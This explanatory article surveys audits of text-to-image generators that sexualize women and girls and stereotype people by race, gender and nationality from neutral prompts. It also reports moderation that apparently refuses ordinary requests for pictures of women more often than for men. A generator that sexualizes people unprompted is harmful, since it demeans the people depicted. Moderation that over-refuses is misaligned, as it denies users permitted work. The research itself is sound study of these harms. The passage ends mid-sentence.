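# How training data leads image generators to sexualize and stereotype people unprompted

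## How a generator fills in what a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. The prompt "a photo of a nurse" specifies an occupation and a medium, but not whether the nurse is a man or a woman, how old the nurse is, or whether the uniform is loose scrubs or something short and tight. A photograph has to show these details, so the generator fills them in from patterns in its training pictures. Running the same prompt a hundred times produces a hundred different nurses, but not an even mix of sexes, ages and uniforms.

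Researchers are particularly worried about two results, both of which stem from how image generators learn. The generators sometimes show women in revealing clothes or sexual poses that the user didn't request, and they repeatedly show the same kind of person for some occupations and traits.

### From captioned pictures to a new picture

Developers train generators on captioned images, which they gather mostly by crawling the web. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIP, a model commonly used to link the words to the pictures. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the same batch. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs. After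 training, images and texts share one space, where closeness measures how well a text fits an image.

A generator's text encoder turns the prompt into the numbers that steer the image. Generators often use the text half of CLIP for this, while others use T5, a language model. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, that developers often take these encoders ready-made and leave them unchanged. If the encoder places "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman", the skew is present before the generator starts making the image.

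A second network produces the image. To train this network in a diffusion model, the training program takes an image, adds a random amount of noise, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, and repeats the process many times. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats for perhaps thirty steps until an image remains. Many newer systems use flow matching, where the network predicts a direction from noise towards an image. Smith and colleagues regard the sources of bias as the same in both. Autoregressive generators instead divide an image into discrete units and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words.

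All of these designs are meant to approximate p(image | text), the probability of each possible picture given the text. The generator then samples a picture from that distribution. Suppose 80 in 100 of the training pictures that go with "nurse" show women. A generator that matched the training pictures perfectly would show a woman 80 times in 100, even though nobody programmed a preference. Because each picture is a random sample, a single one is very weak evidence about a model. Even an estimate from a hundred pictures has a margin of error of about ten percentage points when the true share is near half.

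In practice generators seldom sample from p(image | text) as it stands. They use a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to get sharper results. During training, the program blanks out the caption at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation, the sampler computes both predictions and combines them:

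e = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

Here e is the predicted noise and w is the guidance scale. (*Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in this form; Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight that is lower by one.) The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the predicted noise. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the sampler follows the ordinary prediction for that prompt. Above 1 it goes beyond that prediction, further from pictures in general and towards whatever distinguishes this prompt's pictures. Ho and Salimans found that more guidance improved individual images but made the set of images less varied.

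A toy calculation shows why lost variety matters for the nurse. Suppose women appear in 80% of nurse pictures and 50% of all pictures. On an idealized reading of the formula, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by [p(image | text) / p(image)] raised to the power w − 1. The ratio is 1.6 for women and 0.4 for men, so at w = 2 the odds of a woman rise from 4 to 1 (80%) to 16 to 1 (94%).

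Real samplers follow this only loosely. Ho and Salimans warn that the guided prediction need not correspond to any such reweighting. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) ran four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, at a scale of 7.5. At that setting, the toy calculation would leave one man among some 33,000 nurses and push almost any imbalance to an extreme. Yet 16 of their 80 pairings of occupation and model were within ten points of an even split. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size has to be measured by experiment.

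In many systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model also expands the user's prompt before the generator makes an image. In MiniGPT-5, an early design that Bordes and colleagues describe, the language model's output went into Stable Diffusion as numbers rather than text. In systems like these, the language model shapes the picture along with the user's words, so a skew in the output may come from either the language model or the generator.

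### Requested and unrequested

A *neutral prompt* is a request that names a person, job or object but does not specify the trait being measured, such as gender, race or state of dress. For example, "a photo of a woman" is neutral about clothing but not about gender. *Unrequested sexualization* means nudity, revealing clothing or a sexual pose in an image whose prompt included none of these. *Stereotyping* means a systematic link in the outputs between a social group and a role, trait or setting that the prompt did not specify. One image of a male engineer does not show such a link, but Gupta and Brown's audit found one, with every version of Stable Diffusion drawing at least 96 engineers in 100 as men.

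Sexual images made on request are a different problem from unprompted ones, though the two can look the same in a count. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, contained people in minimal attire, 81% of whom presented as women. According to Chan's *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026), the surge in such images came from users who asked Grok to alter photos others had posted, with instructions such as "put her in a transparent bikini".

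### Measuring exposure

An audit can need thousands of images, so software usually checks them. The standard tool for sexual content is an NSFW classifier, a program that estimates whether an image is sexual or otherwise "not safe for work". *UnsafeBench* (2024) compares eight of the many available classifiers, including NudeNet and the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, on 10,000 hand-labelled images. Some classifiers give a yes or no, while the one in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) sorts images into four levels, from neutral to high.

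These classifiers make more mistakes on images of women than on images of men. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three of them on ordinary, non-sexual photographs of people, so every flag was a false positive. The worst result came from a small network on top of CLIP embeddings, which flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.66% of the images of men in one collection of web photos. At those rates, an auditor who used it on a thousand harmless pictures of each would wrongly report 185 sexualized women and about seven sexualized men. The women in the flagged photos were mostly eating, playing sports or posing for a camera, and the classifier reacted mainly to their faces.

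The other two classifiers did better. A conventional image network flagged 1.2% of women and 0.2% of men in the same collection. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, which blacks out an image if its CLIP embedding lies too close to one of 17 undisclosed concepts, flagged 5.5% of women and 4.1% of men. It also flagged sausages and doughnuts. The size of the gender gap an audit finds can therefore depend on which classifier it uses. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which uses NSFW detection to compare how exposed women and men appear in generated images, warns of this.

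Leu and colleagues did not measure how many sexual images the classifiers let through, partly because they lacked a reliable test set and partly for ethical reasons. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual images, though the test images were deliberately difficult, such as a nude person in a crowd of dressed people.

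A cruder measure avoids the question of what counts as sexual. *Bias at the End of the Score* defines skin exposure by counting pixels:

exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothes + hair)

The numerator excludes facial skin because a close-up portrait would otherwise score like a nude. The result is a share of the visible person, which is easy to compare across thousands of pictures. A male swimmer scores higher than a woman in a clinging dress because the score doesn't measure pose or tight clothing, so it can complement a classifier but not replace one.

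The remaining option is to ask people to rate the images. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated how sexualized the generated people looked, along with their apparent age and social standing. Raters notice poses that a pixel count misses, but using them costs more, which keeps samples small.

### Measuring gender and race

People in generated pictures have no actual gender or race to look up, so audits record perceived gender and perceived race, usually in two gender categories and a handful of racial ones. Common tools are the face classifiers FairFace and DeepFace, or CLIP, which can score whether "man" or "woman" fits the picture better. Some recent audits use a general AI model instead. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign every face to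 exactly one of five categories.

The tools classify gender well. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a test on 1,832 faces generated from prompts that named the gender and race. FairFace and CLIP were right about gender more than 99% of the time and about race 95–96% of the time. DeepFace was right 93% of the time for gender and 88% for race. These faces were probably easy to classify, because a generator prompted with "a Black woman" tends to draw an unmistakable example, whereas a neutral prompt can produce faces that anyone would find hard to classify.

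People find it hard to judge race from images. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two annotators labelled 600 generated images and disagreed with each other on race about as often as either disagreed with the best classifier. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that judging race by sight limits their own audit, and note that people in different parts of the world perceive racial categories differently. Accuracy on race is therefore limited partly by the categories themselves, and better software will not improve it much. People seldom disagree on gender; annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) agreed on it for 95.6% of images.

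Classifier errors could hardly produce a large gender skew where none exists. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which classed 76% of their 8,000 pictures as male. Their validation was limited: one of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the software on 48. But even at the lower figure of 93% accuracy, if every error turned a woman into a man, an even split would read as 57% male, well below 76%. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) makes a similar argument about skews that span several traits. For errors to explain those, the classifier would have to get gender, age and race wrong at once, always in the same direction. A racial gap of five points, however, is small enough that classifier errors might explain it.

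*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) has two further, less obvious weaknesses. It used CLIP to label images from a generator whose text encoder was also CLIP, so the labeler and the generator may share some associations. It also kept only images with a single face and at least 90% confidence about gender, which left people of ambiguous gender out of the count.

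The wording of the prompt also affects what an audit can find. Mucher and colleagues asked for ID-style portraits with a neutral expression and a clean background, which makes race easier to classify but makes the pictures unusable for an audit of clothing or pose. Gupta and Brown tried five neutral phrasings for each job. The standard deviation in the share of men across phrasings averaged 9.6 percentage points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest, which they interpret as growing sensitivity to wording. But with only 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 11 points, so some of the variation is surely noise.

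Judging whether a whole scene is stereotyped is harder than labelling a face. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), ratings by AI models had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings for race, gender, profession and age, but only 0.51 to 0.60 for the other categories. One test picture showed a person driving a golf cart to help someone at a resort. Human raters scored it 4.25, while one of the models scored it zero.

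### Three yardsticks

Once the counting is done, a number like "10% women" still needs something to stand against. Audits use three comparisons. The first is an even split, 50% women and 50% men, or equal shares for each racial group. The second is the world as official statistics describe it, which for occupations in American studies means the tables of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The third is the training data: how many of the pictures behind the word "engineer" showed women in the first place? Only this third comparison can establish *bias amplification*, a larger skew in the generated images than in the matching training images. (Gupta and Brown also use the word "amplification" for the gap to workforce figures, which is a different quantity.)

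The verdicts can differ widely for engineers. Seshadri and colleagues found that women made up 10% of the engineers drawn by an early version of Stable Diffusion. Gupta and Brown took the workforce figure below from US statistics for 2023.

| Yardstick | Women among engineers | Verdict on a generator that draws 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 40 points too few |
| US workforce | 16% | 6 points too few |
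| All training images with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | 15 points too few |
| Only those whose captions name no gender | 10% | No gap |

Seshadri and colleagues compute bias amplification as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. If G is 10, amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points when T is 25, and zero when T is 10. T depends on which training images are counted as matches for a prompt that names no gender, so that choice determines whether the same generator is found to amplify bias or only reproduce it.

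A model can draw too few women by one standard and too many by another. In Gupta and Brown's audit, women made up 12% to 20% of the pilots drawn by the three older models. That is far below half, but well above the 7.0% of American pilots and flight engineers who were women in 2025, so a user who wanted the images to match the workforce would have to ask for fewer women.

Each yardstick has problems. Labour statistics cover one country and use fixed job categories that prompts do not follow. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor, a job in which 29% of American workers are women, or a housekeeper, where the figure is 89%. Gupta and Brown used a weighted figure of 46% and advise caution with it. The training-data yardstick requires access to the data and labels for the people in it. This is now possible for some public collections. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), for example, supplies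 gender and race labels for people in a large web corpus, with a human check on 648 images. Outsiders cannot apply this test to a generator whose maker keeps the data secret. The even split needs no data, but it does need a justification, and Smith and colleagues complain that audits often adopt it without giving one. They add that most studies name an ideal without saying how far a model may deviate from it and still pass.

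Mucher and colleagues call the choice of baseline a normative question and decline to answer it. That seems fair, provided an audit states which baseline it used. Choosing a baseline is harder for sexualization, because no agency publishes figures on how much skin nurses, for example, show at work. An auditor has to use the training pictures as the baseline or compare images of women and men generated from otherwise identical prompts. The second method depends directly on classifiers that produce more false positives for women.

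## Sexualized images from prompts that did not ask for them

Audits of older open generators have found that prompts for women produce sexual images far more often than otherwise identical prompts for men. The rate also varies widely with other words in the prompt, especially country names. Results from newer models are harder to interpret, and few public audits cover the commercial generators that most people use.

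### Women and men

In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (2022), Wolfe, Yang and colleagues tested two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the older VQGAN-CLIP, with prompts that stated only an age from 12 to 18 and the word "girl" or "boy". Each generator produced 100 images per prompt. An NSFW classifier sorted the images into five categories, three of them sexual. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not look at the images for ages under 18 and relied on the classifier's rates instead.

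The classifier flagged up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's images of girls (at age 17) and up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's (at ages 14 and 18). For boys, the rate never passed 9%. Each rate is based on only 100 images, but the gap between girls and boys is too wide to be due to chance.

The 73% is mainly evidence about CLIP. VQGAN-CLIP uses CLIP to score a candidate picture against the prompt, alters the picture to raise the score, and repeats. The part that produces the picture was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and not on captions, so CLIP almost entirely determines how the prompt is depicted. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses only CLIP's text encoder and was trained to generate pictures using captioned web images, so its 42% is better evidence about the generators that people went on to use.

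NSFW classifiers tend to wrongly flag images of women more often, so the gap could be a measurement error. Wolfe and colleagues checked this by having two of the researchers independently rate the 200 VQGAN-CLIP images for age 18 before seeing the classifier's results.

| Who judged the images | Women rated sexualized | Men rated sexualized |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 47% | 3% |
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
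| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |

The classifier missed sexualized images of both women and men, and the gap between them was wider in the human ratings (66 and 76 points) than in the classifier's (44 points). But the ratio was smaller. Sexualized images were about 16 times as common among women as among men by the classifier's count, and only seven or eight times as common by the researchers' counts, so such ratios deserve some caution. The raters also knew what the study was about, could see the person's gender, and counted suggestive framing as well as nudity. Still, nothing in this check suggests that the gap is an artifact of the classifier.

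Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) found the same pattern in adults by accident, and Ghosh told the University of Washington (2023) that it "sort of hit us in the face". For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, they were studying which genders and nationalities Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws by default. For some prompts about women, the generator's safety filter kept returning black squares with a warning about NSFW content.

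The pair then ran their images through the same kind of classifier that Wolfe and colleagues used. Its score for the category "sexy", which covers sexually explicit images short of pornography, averaged 0.26 for images of women and 0.04 for images of men. The prompts were for "a front-facing photo" of a person and did not mention clothes, bodies or poses.

### The effect of naming a country

Ghosh and Caliskan generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts. Each prompt paired one of four descriptions ("person", "man", "woman" or "person of nonbinary gender") with one of six continents, one of 27 countries or no place. The classifier's average scores for women varied greatly between countries.

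| Country in the prompt | "Sexy" score | "Neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Britain | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The Latin American scores would have been even higher if the safety filter had not blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. The researchers also looked at the images and found that American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while many images of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasized the body.

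It is tempting to read 0.77 as "77% of the images were sexual", but the numbers do not work that way. If the classifier divides each image's probability among five exclusive categories, the average scores for two of them cannot add up to more than 1. Colombia's add up to 1.24. Something in the calculation or the reporting is off, and the scores are safer as a ranking than as rates. (The paper also gives the British score as 0.11 in one passage.)

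The ranking supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, which refers to women of color in general. Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico score far higher than the rest, and they are the only countries in the table whose "sexy" score exceeds their "neutral" one, which is the researchers' own test for an NSFW image. India comes next, some way behind. But Egypt, which the researchers list as a sexualized nationality, scores below the United States, and Ethiopia and Japan score below Britain.

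Japan's place at the bottom is surprising because it came first in an earlier test. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries, with 100 images for each. It counted only images in which a detector found exposed genitals, so a bikini or a suggestive pose did not count. More than 75% of the images for Japan met this strict standard, compared with an average of 35% across all 50 countries. European, Asian and Oceanian countries generally had higher rates than African or American ones.

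The two tests differ in at least three ways:

- **Wording.** "Body" invites a picture of a body, while "a front-facing photo of a woman" points towards a face.
- **Model.** Before training version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its developers filtered out sexual images, which they had not done for 1.4. Ghosh and Caliskan used 2.1, a later release.
- **Measure.** One test counted exposed genitals, and the other averaged a score for sexual content short of pornography.

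Neither study can separate these explanations. Schramowski and colleagues repeated their own prompts on version 2.0, and the average rate of nudity fell to 12%. That suggests the change of model mattered a good deal, but version 2.0 also had a different text encoder, so the filtering may not explain the whole drop.

The country test used "body" because the word is ambiguous, and it is at best a borderline neutral prompt. A picture comparing average body shapes would be a sensible response, and prompts for some countries, including the United States, did produce such pictures. The average of 35% nudity shows that the word itself accounts for much of the nudity. But the word is the same for every country, so it cannot explain why Japan's rate was more than double the average. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), by another team, also reports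 a significant number of explicit photos from the prompt "Japan body" on Stable Diffusion, but gives no rate.

Schramowski and colleagues also looked for the cause in LAION-2B-en, the collection of English-captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used CLIP to find the 100 images closest to each "body" phrase. For Japan, 90% of those images showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for the 50 countries. Four of the five countries with the highest percentages were Asian: Japan, Indonesia, Thailand and India.

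The generator's average rate of nudity was 13 points above that of the nearest training images, but for Japan its rate was about 15 points below, so it did not simply exaggerate what was in those images. The comparison is rough, because the 100 nearest neighbours of a phrase are only a tiny part of what shapes the model's response to it. It does show that the association between "Japanese" and nudity was already in the training data.

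The association also appeared in a commercial product. In December 2022, a reporter of Asian heritage at MIT Technology Review (2022) tried Lensa, an app that makes portraits from a user's selfies. Colleagues had received pictures of themselves in roles such as astronaut and warrior. Of the reporter's 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 had extremely skimpy clothes and overtly sexualized poses. The case shows that a customer who supplied only selfies could get a batch of portraits that was 30% sexualized, but one person's results cannot establish a rate for the app or isolate the effect of ethnicity.

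### When a prompt without sexual words is not neutral

I2P, the best-known set of prompts in this field, appears at first to be stronger evidence than any of these tests. Schramowski and colleagues built it from 4,703 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. Text-toxicity software flagged only 1.5% of them, but for prompts in the "sexual" category, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 35% of the time.

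Many of those prompts were probably attempts to get sexual images. The researchers collected them from Lexica, a searchable gallery of generated pictures, by searching for keywords such as "nudity" and "sexual acts" and copying the prompts behind the results. A user can ask for a nude without using a word that a toxicity filter recognizes, for example by describing a classical painting. I2P is a good test of whether a safety measure works on the prompts that people actually write, but its 35% should not be used to estimate how often a generator produces sexualized images for people who wanted ordinary ones.

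### Nonbinary and transgender people

Image generators also sexualize groups other than women. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless and Ross (2023) compared three image generators' responses to prompts naming cisgender and non-cisgender identities. (A cisgender person's gender matches the sex recorded at their birth.) The images consistently showed certain non-cisgender identities as less human, more stereotyped and more sexualized. The researchers also surveyed and interviewed non-cisgender people about the harms they expected and how they would like generators to portray them.

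In the test by Ghosh and Caliskan, the difference was much smaller. Images of nonbinary people had an average "sexy" score of 0.10, compared with 0.04 for men and 0.26 for women. The safety filter did black out some images of nonbinary people from Brazil, Argentina, Venezuela and Russia. The two results are compatible because the generators may associate other identities more strongly with pornography than they do "nonbinary".

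### Who appears when the prompt says "person"

Most prompts do not name a gender or a country, so the risk for an ordinary user depends partly on whom the generator draws by default. To find out, Ghosh and Caliskan used CLIP to turn each image into an embedding. They then compared every picture of "a person" with every picture from a more specific prompt, which gave 2,500 pairs for each specific prompt. A score near 1 means the two sets of pictures are very alike.

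Pictures of "a person" were most similar to pictures of men (0.64), followed by women (0.59) and people of nonbinary gender (0.41). By continent, they were most similar to pictures of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), with Africa and Asia both just above 0.4. By country, similarity ranged from 0.77 for the United States to 0.31 for Papua New Guinea. The researchers conclude that the generator's default person is a light-skinned Western man.

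The same objection applies here as to the CLIP labels in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. The generator's text encoder is also CLIP, so the generator and the measurement may share a bias towards linking "person" with "man". Ghosh and Caliskan reply that CLIP is suitable because the generator uses the same embeddings, and that other researchers have used it this way.

That reply is weak, because the component shared with the generator is the reason to doubt the measurement. Their other defence is better, because they also rated the similarity of image pairs by eye on a five-step scale and report strong agreement with the CLIP scores (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, 0.64 and 0.59 are close, and these similarity scores can reflect lighting or framing as well as gender.

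The NSFW scores allow a rough check without CLIP. If half the pictures of "a person" had shown women, and the generator had sexualized them as much as it did for "woman" prompts, the average "sexy" score would have been about 0.15, halfway between the scores for men (0.04) and women (0.26). The actual average for "person" prompts was 0.06, close to the score for men. This is consistent with the generator mostly showing men when the prompt says "person", although the women it does show may also be less sexualized than those it shows for "woman". Either way, users who type "woman" are the most exposed to unrequested sexualization.

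### Occupations and clothing

Wolfe and colleagues also tested whether CLIP itself links professional women with sex. For each of three fields (science, medicine and business), they took 20 photographs of women and 20 of men from Google image searches such as "female doctor" and "male doctor", leaving out anything suggestive. They then measured how close each photograph lay to two sets of phrases. One set was sexual, with phrases such as "person to kiss" and "person to undress", and the other named professions, such as "surgeon" and "physician". For each photograph they calculated

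s = average similarity to the sexual phrases − average similarity to the professional phrases

and then compared women with men:

d = (average s for women − average s for men) / standard deviation of s over all the photographs

A positive d means that the photographs of women are more strongly associated with the sexual phrases than the photographs of men are. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With two groups of equal size, d cannot exceed 2.

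The researchers tested nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one trained by other developers on the public LAION-400M dataset. The effect was statistically significant in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science, and the largest effect size (d) was 1.20. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from one of these models, in which d was 1.11 for medicine, 0.68 for business and −0.07 for science. The LAION-400M model showed significant effects in all three fields, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's private data.

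Since d is a relative measure, an effect of 1.20 means that CLIP comes closer to matching a sexual phrase, rather than "executive", with photographs of female executives than with photographs of male ones. It may still match the women's photographs with "executive". Google's pictures of female and male executives may also differ in age or styling, and CLIP could be responding to those differences.

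A related experiment avoided this problem by comparing photographs of the same women in different clothes. The standardized photographs showed ten white women expressing anger, sadness, happiness or no emotion, wearing either a black shirt or a bra. Seven of the nine models associated anger significantly more strongly with the women when they wore shirts, and five did the same for sadness, while happiness showed no consistent effect. When Wolfe and colleagues used a CLIP-based program to caption the photographs, the captions contained words for emotion less than half as often when the woman was in a bra. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who attribute fewer thoughts and feelings to women in sexualized pictures.

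One might expect generators built on such encoders to sexualize women at work. A recent audit of clothing suggests that, by one measure at least, they do not. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, tested four open models: Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ. They generated women and men in pairs from the same random starting noise, so that only the gender word differed within a pair. A language model that can read images, under instructions not to mention gender, then recorded which visual features were present. The gap for a feature is

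gap = share of women's images with the feature − share of men's images with the feature

In plain portraits ("a realistic photograph of a woman"), the gap between women and men for bare shoulders was about 0.6, where 1 would mean that every woman had bare shoulders and no man did. The gap disappeared when the prompt added one of 20 occupations, because the generators dressed both women and men in work clothes.

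Bare shoulders are not sexual in themselves, and counting them does not capture pose. Chakraborty and colleagues found a different gap when prompts named an occupation, with women more often shown idle or posing and men more often shown working. The result on exposed skin still suggests that a strong cue about clothing can override whatever the model associates with women in general. It may also help explain why the plain prompts in the earlier tests gave such high rates, since they did not specify clothing and gave the generator little information beyond age, gender or country.

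Many everyday prompts describe more than a simple portrait but don't name a job. *Bias at the End of the Score* uses full-body prompts like these, such as a person eating an orange or holding a suitcase, to test whether reward models (programs that score images and help tune generators) increase sexualization.

### Newer models and safe training data

If sexual images in the training data cause the problem, a model trained without them should be much less prone to it. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with F-Lite, which its developer, Freepik, says it trained only on images marked as safe for work. The researchers gave both models prompts about men, women and nonbinary people with features such as a straight nose, a hooked nose or narrow lips, which a language model had classed as positive, negative or neutral. None of the prompts were designed to get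 around the models' safety training.

Sixty people rated 1,200 of the images, with three raters for each image. All the raters were women or nonbinary people aged 18 to 35 who lived in Britain and used social media regularly. On a six-point scale from safe to not safe for work, 56% of the ratings were at the safest point and 22% were in the upper half, which the researchers treat as sexualized. Agreement between raters was moderate. The analysis found no significant difference between the two models, so it gives no sign that F-Lite's safer data had solved the problem, though the models may still differ.

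The 22% is not directly comparable with the earlier figures. It covers men as well as women, and the prompts asked for full-length photographs and drew attention to people's looks. The study also uses "neutral" differently, counting a prompt for a woman with narrow lips as neutral because the description is neither flattering nor unflattering.

More surprisingly, the paper concludes that neutral descriptions of women produced the least sexualized images, while negative descriptions produced more sexualized images for every gender. Taken at face value, this would complicate the idea that the word "woman" is enough to trigger sexualized images.

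The direction of this result may be wrong. The researchers compared the groups with a function from statsmodels, a widely used statistics package, that subtracts the first group's average from the second's. Under that convention, the published differences mean the opposite of the paper's stated conclusion. Neutral prompts for women would have received sexualization ratings 0.47 points higher on the six-point scale than negative prompts for women, and 0.62 points higher than flattering prompts for men.

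This reading would make the study agree with the other audits, which all found women more sexualized than men. It would also remove an oddity elsewhere in the paper, where flattering prompts supposedly made women look more "exaggeratedly ugly" than neutral ones did. But the researchers may have reversed the signs before publishing them, in which case their text is right. Until someone reanalyses the ratings, the claim that unflattering descriptions lead generators to sexualize people is too uncertain to rely on. The overall rate of 22% does not depend on the signs.

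### Commercial generators

Nearly all of these numbers come from open models, several of which are now obsolete. Wolfe and colleagues left out DALL-E, OpenAI's generator at the time, because the company had added bias mitigations that outsiders could not examine. Ghosh and Caliskan chose Stable Diffusion partly because its training data was public, according to the University of Washington.

Few public audits measure unrequested sexualization in the leading commercial generators of 2026, and most measure other things. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) quantifies gender and skin tone in images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, but not sexualization. AI Forensics measured how much people were wearing in Grok's images, but did not separate what users had requested from what the generator had added. Rates from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.1 are a poor substitute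 for audits of current systems.

Moderation makes such audits harder to interpret. Auditors never see the images a commercial service blocks, so their counts reflect what reaches users rather than what the model tends to generate. Moderation may also differ by gender. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites work by Balestri on ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which found stricter moderation of sexual and female-specific content than of violent or male-specific content. A service moderated this way could show very few sexualized women but refuse ordinary requests for pictures of women more often than those for pictures of men, so an audit would need to report refusals as well as images.

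## Stereotyped people and objects from neutral prompts

Image generators fill in details other than clothing when a prompt leaves them out. Since 2022, researchers have counted who appears when a prompt names a job, a chore or just "a person", and looked at what kind of car or kitchen appears when the prompt doesn't describe one. Most of these audits found strong defaults, though the defaults differ between models. It is harder to say when a default counts as a stereotype, because a generator that draws only male construction workers is close to accurate if nearly all construction workers are men.

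### The first large audits

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of the face of" followed by one of ten descriptions, and generated 100 images for each. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces, "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "a person cleaning" produced only feminine faces. The researchers judged the images by eye and chose these descriptions as striking cases, so the results show that some ordinary prompts trigger stereotypes but don't measure how many do.

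For ten jobs, again with 100 images each, the researchers compared the generator's output with US labour statistics. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of photographs for each self-identified gender (male or female) and race (white, Black or Asian), then gave each generated face the labels of the nearest averages. This method labelled 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in the American workforce, and every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant as female. The results for cooks and chefs suggest that prestige mattered too. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. The generator drew most chefs as white and most cooks as non-white, although white people make up a larger share of American cooks than of American chefs.

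The percentages are less precise than they look. The method used CLIP, which also supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and it had no label for Latino faces, so it had to count them as white, Black or Asian. These limitations could shift the figures by some percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain a 43-point gap.

Objects had defaults as well. The researchers generated household objects from prompts that named no place and compared them with images whose prompts added "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa". The North American versions were the closest match for all of the backyards, 99% of the front doors and armchairs, and 96% of the kitchens. Europe wasn't one of the options, so a European kitchen would probably have counted as North American. This makes the result better evidence of a Western default than of a specifically American one.

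When a prompt named a nationality, the generator changed details the prompt did not mention. An American man "with his car" got a shiny new one, while Ethiopian and Iraqi men got broken-down ones. Prompts that contradicted a stereotype often failed to remove it. Most images of "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin, some of them with blue eyes. Asking for "a wealthy African man and his house" put the man in a suit but did not improve the house. DALL-E, OpenAI's generator at the time, depicted "a disabled woman leading a meeting" as a visibly disabled person listening to someone else. When the prompt said "blonde" instead of "disabled", the problem disappeared.

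These are examples from 2022 models, not rates, and the DALL-E images came from the first page of results. *BiasIG* (2026), which tested eight open generators, found that more advanced models show less "explicit" bias, the kind that appears when the prompt specifies people's traits.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, object to assigning a race or gender to people who do not exist, so they devised a way to compare images without doing so. They generated 2,040 reference images from 68 prompts, each combining one of four gender terms ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person") with one of 17 options for ethnicity. A model that answers questions about pictures turned each image into an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorted the embeddings into 24 groups of similar images. The prompts behind a group's images show roughly which genders and ethnicities it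 contains, though no group stands for a single identity.

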